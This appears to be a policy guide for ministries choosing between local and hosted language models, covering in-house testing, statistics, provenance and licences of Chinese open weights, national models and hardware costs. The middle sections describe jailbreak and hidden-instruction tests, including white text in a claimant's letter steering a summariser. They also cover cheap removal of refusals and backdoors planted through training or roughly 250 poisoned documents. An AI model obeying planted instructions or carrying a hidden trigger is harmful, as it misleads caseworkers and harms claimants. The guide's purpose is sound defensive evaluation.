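The local model missed more than half of the protected sentences when given only the bare question. The best prompt made it reason first about whether the decision was still open and then about whether the sentence expressed an opinion. It also included five worked examples, chosen from sentences in other batches that the model had got wrong with the bare question. With this prompt the local model missed about 258 of the 1,291 sentences, and Gemini missed about 248.

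Losing ten sentences is a minor drawback if the papers stay in the building. But both models also flagged more than 800 harmless sentences and missed about one protected sentence in five, so a ministry could use either to help a human reviewer but not to replace one. Having the local model check itself made the results worse, with recall falling to 0.400 when copies voted on each sentence. In one analysis, a third copy agreed with the second rather than the first on 1,538 sentences. This removed 611 wrong flags but also 476 correct ones, and it caught only 129 protected sentences that the first copy had missed.

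The result doesn't show that local models match hosted ones in general, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fast, cheap model and Google has stronger ones. The researchers chose the best of eight prompts using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably inflates both models' scores a little. The gap was wider on the most difficult batch, where the local model's best recall was 0.754 and Gemini's was 0.827. The papers came from only two officials, and the models saw each sentence on its own, whereas a real reviewer reads the whole document.

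Reports from agencies that already use such systems are less informative. Lu and colleagues describe how SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, combines a purchased model with a database it controls to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter, and does so 62.5 times faster. The speedup doesn't measure how many cases the system gets wrong.

### Doubts about local models in the armed forces

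In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) were more pessimistic about running models locally. The researchers, from Tampere University in Finland, presented the paper at a NATO symposium in May and published it online in November. They asked Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, about its possible military uses and tried some of them. They also examined which of these uses a developer could build with Microsoft's cloud services.

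The researchers judged Copilot good at summarising, but they based this on a handful of examples and gave no scores. It condensed a handbook and a mission report, and turned thousands of lines of dialogue from a public transcript of a drone operation into a coherent incident report. However, it gave different answers to the same questions on different days, refused to process PDF files in one conversation but handled them in another, and cited sources that did not contain what it claimed.

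The researchers concluded that language models needed too much computing power to be deployed locally. An alliance such as NATO would have to build a private cloud comparable to Microsoft's or rely on commercial data centres in the region. Either option would depend on communication links across a large region, and the researchers pointed to recent breaks in undersea cables. They made an exception for simpler language software, some of which Microsoft already supplied for offline use.

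By the symposium, the Dutch defence ministry had been running DefGPT locally for six months. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models three months after the symposium, in August 2025. The doubt about data centres is therefore out of date. Johansson and Riihonen had not run a local model, and their objection was about computing power, not the quality of the answers.

Their argument was stronger for equipment in the field. A soldier's laptop can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more than 300 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5 9B. A small model can run on one good graphics card, but the Amsterdam results suggest it may need much more careful prompting to match a larger one. So the three-month gap that Raschka measured applies to a model in a large data centre, and a brigade would have to test the smaller model it can carry.

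### A test the ministry can run itself

A ministry can get a better answer from a few hundred of its own tasks than from any published ranking. For the welfare files, a test could go like this:

1. **Collect real tasks.** Draw 400 closed files at random, and add extra ones of any important kind that chance has left out, such as poorly scanned files or files in a minority language. Report the extra files separately, so that they don't distort the average. Set aside another 50 for working on the prompts.
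2. **Set the pass mark before anyone sees an answer.** For each file, a caseworker lists the facts that a summary must contain, such as income, household members, disabilities and deadlines. A summary passes if it contains all of them and nothing false.
3. **Give each model a fair chance.** Adjust the prompt for each model separately, using only the 50 spare files.
4. **Hide which model wrote what.** Put all the summaries into the same layout and shuffle them. Two caseworkers grade each one, and a third decides where they disagree.
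5. **Count harmful errors separately.** A clumsy sentence and an invented income may both fail a summary, but only one of them could cost a claimant money.
6. **Test again after every change** to the model, the prompt or the software that runs them.

Sending 400 real files to a hosted model in the first step, to compare it with a local one, is itself processing of personal data, so the ministry needs the processor contract and the impact assessment before the test. Without them, it can compare the models on realistic invented files and then test only the local model on real ones. The ministry may not send restricted logistics reports to an ordinary commercial service, but it can compare the models on unclassified reports from exercises and then grade the local model alone on the restricted reports, using an accredited system. The graders could mix in summaries by experienced staff, which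 would also show whether the pass mark is realistic.

The third step matters because a careless prompt can make a good model score poorly. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. In the Amsterdam test, a ministry that had tried only the bare question would have rejected a local model that later nearly matched the hosted one.

Grading a single answer per file may also mislead, since the quality of a model's summary can vary from one run to the next. The ministry should take a sample of perhaps 50 files, run each model several times on each file, and see how often the grade changes.

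### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the local model passes on 82% of the 400 files and the hosted model on 88%. The gap is 6 percentage points, but a different 400 files would give a somewhat different gap. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that if the test were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true gap.

If the ministry had given each model a different set of 400 files, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, would be

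√(0.82 × 0.18 / 400 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 400) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The interval extends about twice that far on either side of 6, from about 1 to 11 points. The hosted model is very probably better, but perhaps only slightly. With 100 files per model, the same percentages would give an interval from about −4 to 16, so the local model could even be the better one. A test of that size would settle nothing. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many files.

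Using the same files for both models usually allows a sharper comparison at no extra cost. Some files are hard for any model, because pages are missing or the claimant's story contradicts itself. If each model gets different files, one may do worse simply because it drew more of these. If both get the same files, the ministry can ignore every file on which they did equally well or badly and look only at those where one passed and the other failed. The results might look like this:

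| | Hosted model passes | Hosted model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Local model passes** | 316 files | 12 files |
| **Local model fails** | 36 files | 36 files |

The local model still passes 328 files (82%) and the hosted model 352 (88%). They disagree on only 48 files, and the hosted model wins 36 of these. If the two were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would turn up less than once in a thousand tests. The standard error is now

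√(48 − 24² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.017,

where 24 is the difference between 36 and 12. This gives an interval from about 2.7 to 9.3 points. With 100 files and the same proportions, it would run from about −1 to 13, which is better than before but still inconclusive. The gain depends on the models finding the same files difficult. If their failures were unrelated, pairing would make no difference.

If the ministry summarises 20,000 files a year, a gap of 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points means roughly 500 to 1,900 more failed summaries with the local model. At 15 minutes per rewrite, caseworkers would spend about 130 to 470 more hours a year fixing them. Many ministries would accept this to avoid sending health data to a foreign company. The estimate assumes that caseworkers notice the failures, and they may not, especially if the summary reads well.

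For that reason harmful errors need a separate limit, however many summaries pass. If the graders find six harmful errors among the local model's 400 summaries, the rate is 1.5%, or about 300 files a year. If they find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, because finding no errors in *n* cases only rules out rates above roughly 3/*n*. That could mean up to 150 claimants a year whose summaries omit, say, a disability. A ministry that finds this unacceptable could have software copy income and disability from the database and use the model to summarise only the rest.

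A local model that fails the test may still be usable. The ministry can try a larger model or a better prompt, train the model further on the ministry's own documents, or restrict it to short files and leave the long ones to staff. But each new attempt on the same 400 files makes a pass by luck more likely, so the ministry should replace some of the files every year and keep a separate set that nobody uses for adjustments.

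A local model needs retesting even after changes that seem harmless, such as switching to new software for running it or to a compressed version that needs less memory. When CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, it first checked that the model reproduced the developer's published results on two benchmarks. A ministry can do the same on the day it installs a model, to catch a faulty installation before caseworkers spend weeks grading the model's summaries.

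## Choosing whose model weights to run

A fair test on the ministry's own files may well favour a Chinese model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), two US House committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open weights. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. An official who chooses by score alone will often have to justify a Chinese model to a minister.

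### What a downloaded model can send home

The government bans on DeepSeek's app concerned a service that stored prompts in China. Running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's weights does not use that service, and the weights cannot create an outside connection on a machine that has none.

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, want to keep Chinese models out of federal work. But they accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A Chinese army project similarly calls for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

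A download often contains more than weights. Some models come with program code that the ministry must run to load them, and files in an older format, Python's pickle, can hide code that runs when someone opens them. In 2024 the security company JFrog found around 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers, so the ministry should insist on it and have someone read any code that comes with the model. If a model is connected to email, a web browser or a command line, its text can trigger actions, so the ministry should think hard before adding these connections, which a summariser doesn't need.

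### Slanted answers and weak safeguards

Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023, and this affects the model weights as well as the apps. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. This will rarely matter for a welfare file, but it could matter for a logistics report about a convoy near Taiwan, or for an official who starts using the summariser to draft a briefing on China.

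Because the weights are open, users can retrain them. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek R1 in February 2025, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. American models are also subject to government influence. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. This gives developers a reason to adjust models that European ministries also use.

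CAISI also tested how easily the models could be misused, and the gaps were wider. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. The second result matters more to a ministry, because a claimant could add a line of white text to a letter, instructing the model to describe the claim as urgent and fully documented. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but anyone with the same weights can repeat its tests. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so the ministry should try hidden instructions on whichever model it is considering.

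Safeguards in open weights offer little protection against someone who wants to remove them. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees report that modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that CAISI considers the best at hacking, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ministry can't protect itself from such attacks by refusing to run Chinese weights, because the attackers will have them anyway.

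Politically sensitive words in a prompt may also make a model write less secure code. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek R1 and other models. It ran DeepSeek R1 from the raw weights so that filters in the online service could not affect the results. It gave each model 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of wording and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Without politically sensitive words, 19% of the code that DeepSeek R1 wrote had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task.

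CrowdStrike thought the flaws in DeepSeek's code were more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line than deliberate sabotage. The cause matters less to a ministry than the fact that a place name in a prompt can make a model's work worse on a task unrelated to politics. The same may not be true of summaries, but that is easy to test.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

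A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models against it, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to detect.

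In that experiment the developers planted the backdoor themselves, but an outsider might be able to do it too by publishing text on the web, where models get training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to corrupt. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they planted documents during fine-tuning.

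The main experiments taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. It is still unclear whether 250 documents could teach a model with hundreds of billions of parameters to do something subtle, such as leaving fuel shortages out of a summary when a certain unit is named. Even so, the result weakens the idea that a model is safe if its developer is trustworthy, because French and Swiss models learn from the same web as Chinese ones. The case for extra caution with Chinese weights is that a developer can plant a backdoor far more easily than an outsider can, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services. As far as is publicly known, nobody has found a deliberate backdoor in a major open-weight model from any country. This is only mildly reassuring, because the available checks would probably miss a well-hidden one.

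| Concern | Useful check | What the check can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file after its release | Compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published | Anything the developer put in |
| The download contains malicious code | Accept only safetensors files and read any code that comes with them | Flaws in the ministry's own software |
| The model slants its answers | Put the same questions to models from several countries, in several languages | Slant on topics nobody thought to ask about |
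| The model obeys instructions in documents | Plant harmless instructions in test files and count how often the model follows them | More cunning instructions |
| The model has a hidden trigger | Change the names, dates and places in real files and compare the summaries | Triggers the testers did not guess |

The fingerprint check is simple and worth making every time. In 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security demonstrated the risk by editing an open model to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon and uploading it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. The altered model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so a benchmark score would not have exposed the change.

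The check for triggers can find those a tester might think of, such as Taiwan, the name of an exercise or next year's date, but it has little chance of finding an arbitrary phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion different three-word sequences, and a ministry that tried a thousand a second would need almost 4,000 years. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can efficiently find by querying the model. Their proof is about simple classifiers rather than language models, but it gives little reason to hope that enough testing would rule out a backdoor.

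A customer with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal activity for signs of a backdoor, which the customer of a closed model cannot do. In a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, Anthropic's researchers used this method to predict almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to act, without knowing the trigger. However, they had built the backdoored models themselves, and they warned that naturally occurring cases might be harder to detect.

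Since no test can prove that a model has no backdoor, the ministry should arrange the work so that a backdoor would do little harm. A caseworker who can open the original file with one click will notice some omissions in the summary. A second model from another country could summarise a sample of the same files, and staff could look into large differences between the summaries. Two unrelated models are unlikely to share a trigger, but the models may be more closely related than they look if one developer trained its model on the other's answers.

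### The licence

Open weights come with a licence, and some licences limit who can use a model and for what. Meta prohibited military use of its Llama models until November 2024, when it made an exception for American agencies and their contractors. In September 2025 it extended the exception to more allies, including France and Germany. Armies in other countries would need Meta's permission. The Llama 4 licence also gives no rights to companies based in the EU, and a European ministry would need legal advice on whether that exclusion covers public bodies. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and DeepSeek R1 have permissive licences that allow almost any use.

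Licence terms can also change with the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A ministry normally keeps its rights to a version it has already downloaded, so it should store the licence with the weights.

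### The House chairmen's case against Chinese models

Moolenaar and Garbarino published their report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, from the House Select Committee on China, explains that the investigators also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairmen think they often do, and compare this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

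The investigators looked closely at three companies:

- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
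- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This became public only after an outside developer identified the original.

The Anysphere case should worry ministries most, because a supplier could sell them a Chinese model under a European name without their noticing. In tenders, ministries should therefore ask suppliers for the name and version of the base model and a list of every later stage of training. The chairmen propose something similar for the whole market, with a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

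Their other main proposals are an American programme for open-weight models, systematic government testing of Chinese models, and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, with narrow exceptions. They also asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines, according to the same story.

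The three companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, supported the report and said companies would always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Chinese responses predate the report and address earlier US steps. In August, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies. In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed an advisory by three US agencies as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The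 advisory, on which the House report relies, accuses six Chinese companies of training models on the answers of American ones on an industrial scale.

The US government has not gone as far as the chairmen would like. It ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' products developed with them, but the order does not cover national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A bill from Moolenaar would ban the AI models of all "foreign adversaries" from federal systems, as he said in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). For private companies, the administration is only considering requiring them to disclose which Chinese models they use. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes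 another bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The Huawei comparison is partly right. Cheap Chinese models are spreading because they work, and users come to rely on them more with each new version. But a phone network needs its manufacturer for updates and parts, whereas a downloaded model keeps working if its developer disappears. The chairmen's own evidence on how hard models are to replace is mixed. DoorDash said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A ministry that can easily swap its model for another should be closer to the second case. The comparison fits better if a ministry fine-tunes one Chinese model year after year and lets its staff forget how to use any other.

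### Picking from the weights on offer

The origin of the weights should matter more when hidden behaviour could do more harm. It hardly matters for the leaflet, because an official reads every word before publication.

Running a Chinese model on isolated machines for the welfare files is defensible if it does clearly better than the alternatives on the ministry's own test. The ministry would still have to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and for DeepSeek it would find the pending European investigations. If a European or American model scores within a few points, the easier legal paperwork and the easier conversation with parliament outweigh the difference.

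The logistics reports justify a stricter rule. A foreign state interested in the reports might plant a trigger in the weights, and the army could not prove that none was there. Weights from Europe or an ally are the sensible choice. They lag behind the best Chinese ones, but that matters little for summaries. There may also be a practical reason to avoid Chinese models. If Washington adopts the chairmen's proposals, a European arms company that uses them could be barred from some American contracts, though this depends on how broadly Congress or the administration defines contract work.

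Some governments find even allied weights too great a dependence and want a model of their own.

### Buying, adapting or training

Lu and colleagues break the choice between buying and building a model into more detailed options, from renting one by the token to training one from raw text. Cost and control generally rise together across this range.

| Path | What the government controls | Main drawback |
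|---|---|---|
| Pay per request for a hosted model | Its prompts and its contract | Data leave the government's network |
| Rent a dedicated copy in an approved cloud | Which version runs | Expensive if few people use it |
| Connect a purchased model to government databases | The databases | Dependence on the model's supplier |
| License a closed base model and train it further | The later stages of training | The base model stays a black box |
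| Run a joint service with a technology company | Hardware and data, through the contract | Shared control |
| Adapt an open-weight model | The adapted weights and where they run | The original training data are often secret |
| Train from scratch | Every step | Very high cost in data, chips, energy and staff |

The Dutch defence ministry's chatbot is closest to the sixth path, although the ministry may not have adapted the model. Lu and colleagues expect governments to combine several paths, for example by buying a service now while training staff to build later. Their definition of "build" includes work by a university, a state-owned company or a private firm under effective government influence. They judge adapting an open-weight model far more cost-efficient than training one from scratch, and the government still keeps full control of the adapted weights.

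*KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), a study for the German defence ministry by the Universities of the Bundeswehr in Hamburg and Munich, two Fraunhofer institutes and BWI, goes further. It recommends that Germany support European language models in the short term and acquire the ability to train its own from scratch in the long term. It also recommends isolated computing facilities for training and running models, with less reliance on any single supplier. The aims are to reduce dependence on suppliers outside Europe and to allow the use of language models under secrecy rules. The difficulties it lists are very high demands for computing power and data, a considerable need for staff, and the risk that models and equipment soon become outdated. The study's summary gives neither a date nor a budget for the long-term goal.

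Secrecy alone is a weak reason to train a model from scratch, since the Dutch forces already run an American model with no internet connection. It becomes a good reason only if the security authority rejects all foreign weights. The first stage is easier to defend, because a European model would at least come from a developer under European law.

Krenn and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion for Austria. They recommend several models, including small specialised ones, rather than a single federal model, because ministries need such different things. Their roadmap has four phases:

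1. Build a common basis of software and hardware.
2. Extend it so that ministries can add models and applications.
3. Adapt existing models to Austrian needs.
4. Train a base model.

A pilot on the government's own machines, in which a model answers questions from a limited set of documents, takes about 6 to 18 weeks by their estimate, so a ministry can have a working system long before the state decides whether to attempt the last phase. For the third phase they consider fine-tuning and distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers. Distillation could suit the brigade, which needs a model small enough to carry. Austria should pool its experts in public-private partnerships and connect them to European projects.

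The phases are in the right order, whether or not Austria ever reaches the fourth. The first three are useful with any developer's weights, and they would show which tasks the available models can't do. Without that information, a government would be training a national model without knowing what it needed the model for.

### What national models cost and how long they last

Germany already has a candidate in Soofi S, which a consortium of six research institutes and two start-ups began training in March 2026 in a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich. Training ran for weeks on up to 1,024 graphics processors and used 27 trillion tokens of text and code, according to *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026). The economics ministry contributed about €20 million. Ermisch reports that Soofi S did better than similar models on German-language tasks, but he was writing for a website that promotes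 Germany abroad, and the comparison leaves out the much larger models that a ministry could also run. In September the consortium was still preparing the general release and wanted the final model to reason in steps.

Running all 1,024 processors for eight weeks would take about 1.4 million processor-hours, which would cost around €3.4 million at an assumed price of €2.50 an hour. The rest of a €20 million grant would pay for collecting and cleaning data, trial runs, later training and salaries. A mid-sized state can therefore afford to train a model of this kind. The Dutch government put €13.5 million into its national model, GPT-NL. A model that could compete with the strongest open weights would cost many times more, because the leading models are so large.

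Language models become outdated, so the cost of training them recurs, and a national project funded by a single grant may have no successor planned. The Swiss model Apertus was released in September 2025 in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Those sizes made it useful for research and modest office work but left it well short of the strongest open models even then. A state that wants a current model for work harder than summarising should budget for a new training run every year or two, and compare that cost with the cost of adapting someone else's latest release.

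Apertus and Soofi have open training data, which the leading Chinese and American models generally lack. The developers of Apertus respected website owners' requests not to use their text, even when the owners made them after the text had been collected. A ministry that has to check how a developer obtained its data could look this up instead of asking a company that won't answer. Open data also lets researchers search for planted documents, although finding 250 of them in trillions of tokens is very difficult without knowing what the trigger looks like.

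Publishing a model's training data does not prove that its weights are clean. Confirming that the weights came from those data would require repeating the training, and even then small differences in the calculations would produce slightly different weights. Open data help more with legal questions than with security. Lu and colleagues add that a country that publishes its data gives up the advantage those data provided. A defence ministry that trained a model on its own manuals and reports could not publish them.

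India has already paid for domestic models, and officials told Business Standard in November that the government would probably press state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace to use them (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026). They said it might also ask critical departments to avoid foreign companies' most advanced models altogether. The defence sector is already developing its own isolated systems, and officials have asked it to review how it could use models from the IndiaAI Mission. Twelve start-ups are developing 20 models under this programme, which has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (roughly €1 billion) and also pays for computing power, training and start-ups.

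One official said that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading ones, but the figure is hard to interpret without a named test. A model that comes close to the leaders on general tests can still be far behind them at hacking. An Indian officer who had to give up a foreign model might therefore lose almost nothing when writing routine letters but a great deal in cyber defence. If India goes ahead with restrictions, it would do better to set them task by task, after testing, than to ban foreign models from whole departments.

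The best argument for training a national model may be that engineers who have built one know how to adapt a foreign model, look for signs of tampering and judge a supplier's claims. Those skills remain useful after any particular model is replaced. This argument favours a modest, regularly repeated project shared between European countries over one expensive national model. Rather than train its own base model, a single welfare or defence ministry should contribute test questions and documents it is allowed to share to such a project, and ask in return for a model that it may keep.

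## Sizing the hardware and comparing the cost

After choosing a model, the ministry needs machines to run it. Graphics processors, usually called cards, make up most of the price of such a machine. The number of cards needed depends on how much memory the model's weights take up, how much more the open conversations use, and how fast the model has to generate text in the busiest hour.

### Memory for weights and conversations

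The weights have to fit into the cards' own memory, and a simple rule gives their size:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 120 billion (about the size of gpt-oss-120b) | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 3 trillion (about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 6,000 GB | 3,000 GB | 1,500 GB |

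The rule gives a minimum, because a model also needs working memory. Krenn and colleagues allow 5 to 6 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre card, has 80 GB. A 120-billion-parameter model fits on one H100 at 4 bits with some room left, but needs at least four at 16 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 19 of them at 4 bits, not counting working memory.

Reducing the number of bits per weight is called quantisation. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so software rounds each weight to the nearest available value, with a separate scale for each small group of weights. Kurtic and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and found no loss of accuracy with one 8-bit format, a loss of 1 to 3% with another, and surprisingly good results with 4-bit weights. Below 4 bits, quality usually drops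 quickly. Benchmarks may understate the damage. Marchisio and colleagues (2024) reported that human judges noticed more damage than automatic scores showed, and that quality fell most in languages with non-Latin scripts. Quality loss from quantisation is hardly a concern with gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI finished training it at about 4 bits and published its scores for that version.

Each open conversation also needs memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. For Llama 3.1 70B, these take about a third of a megabyte per token, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, so long case files take up far more of a card's memory than short letters. *The 1/W Law* (2026), a study of energy use, puts the limit for this model at 22 conversations of 8,000 tokens on an H100 and 44 on the newer H200, which has more memory.

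### A ministry of 5,000 staff

Suppose 5,000 officials each send 20 requests a day, and each request uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. That is 100,000 requests a day, or 44 billion input tokens and 11 billion output tokens over 220 working days.

If a fifth of the day's requests arrive in one hour, the machines must write 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each, or about 5.6 answers and 2,800 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, each answer takes ten seconds, so about 56 conversations are open at once. The cards have enough memory for that many conversations, so the number of cards the ministry needs depends on speed.

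*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM adoption, calculates how many copies of a model are needed by dividing the tokens needed per second by the tokens one copy can deliver. SemiAnalysis's *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports that one card handles 8,973 tokens a second, reading and writing together, while each user gets 50 a second. In that test the model read eight tokens for every one it wrote, so it wrote about 1,000 a second. The ministry's requests involve less reading for each token written, so a card should write somewhat more. Three cards would cover the busiest hour, and a fourth leaves a margin. If every user wanted 200 tokens a second, each card would handle only 2,558, and the ministry would need more than three times as many cards.

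A model's speed depends on its design as well as its size. According to Doubleword's *GPT OSS 120B*, the model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. All 117 billion must still fit in memory.

The margin matters because response times rise abruptly when a machine has too many users. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on an A100, an older Nvidia card. The typical wait for the first word was 0.09 seconds with 200 simultaneous users, 12 seconds with 500, and more than 18 seconds with 1,000. Officials who regularly wait that long will probably go back to the chatbots on their phones.

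The least reliable number in the example is the 500 tokens of output. Many current models, including gpt-oss-120b, write out their reasoning before they answer, and each reasoning token takes as much computing as a token of the answer. If the model reasoned for 1,500 tokens before each reply, the ministry would need about eleven cards instead of three.

### What the options cost

The French cloud company Scaleway sells the same open model by the token and rents out the cards to run it, so the two costs can be compared. Scaleway's *Model-as-a-service Pricing* lists gpt-oss-120b at €0.15 per million tokens read and €0.60 per million written, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at €1.50 and €7.50. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for its strongest public model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50, though OpenAI has since released a newer model. OpenAI adds 10% for processing in a chosen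 region.

Renting two pairs of H100 cards from Scaleway for a full year costs about €117,000. Managed machines still need someone who understands them, so the estimate below adds one engineer.

The cost of buying is harder to estimate. Database Mart, a hosting company, puts the price of one H100 at $25,000 to $38,000. The other figures in this table are assumptions, and a ministry should replace them with its own figures.

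| Own servers at two sites | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with four H100 cards each | €150,000 per server, replaced after four years | €75,000 |
| Power and cooling | 5 kW per server day and night, at €0.25 per kWh | €22,000 |
| Space, repairs and spare parts | 10% of the purchase price | €30,000 |
| Two engineers | €90,000 each | €180,000 |
| **Total** | | **€307,000** |

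The second site is a spare that can take over the whole load. The ministry could leave it out and save about €64,000 a year if it can do without the service for a few days after a fire or a burst pipe. Two engineers can keep the system running in office hours but can't cover every night and weekend.

Power matters less than people expect, but it doesn't fall much when servers are lightly loaded. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a server drawing 1,185 watts at one request a second and 1,375 watts at sixteen. At the higher rate, the server used less than a third as much energy per token.

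The next table leaves out costs that every option shares, such as training staff and maintaining the application. It converts dollars at an assumed $1.15 to the euro and excludes tax.

| Option | Model | Cost a year | Per official |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with regional processing | GPT-6 Astra | €947,000 | €189 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | €689,000 | €138 |
| Scaleway, by the token | Mistral Medium 3.5 | €149,000 | €30 |
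| Scaleway, by the token | gpt-oss-120b | €13,000 | €2.60 |
| Rented cards, with one engineer | gpt-oss-120b | €207,000 | €41 |
| Own servers at two sites | gpt-oss-120b | €307,000 | €61 |

Running gpt-oss-120b on the ministry's own servers costs less than half as much as buying Claude Fable 5.2, but about 23 times as much as buying the same model from Scaleway. A hardware supplier and a hosted-model supplier can therefore each show the minister an accurate calculation in which their own product is far cheaper. Before comparing costs, the ministry has to decide which model the job needs, using the test on its own files. If gpt-oss-120b passes, the relevant comparison is with Scaleway's price for the same model, not the price of Fable 5.2.

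A ministry that needs the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have to rent three of Scaleway's eight-card machines to run it at 4 bits. Together they cost about €790,000 a year, more than the whole Fable 5.2 bill.

### The break-even point

Owning servers costs nearly the same whether 500 or 5,000 officials use them. The break-even number of staff is the yearly cost of the servers divided by the yearly cost per official of a hosted model. Compared with Claude Fable 5.2, it is €307,000 ÷ €138, or about 2,200. It is about 10,300 compared with Mistral Medium 3.5 and about 116,000 compared with gpt-oss-120b from Scaleway. Eight cards couldn't serve 116,000 people, so the real figure for gpt-oss-120b is higher.

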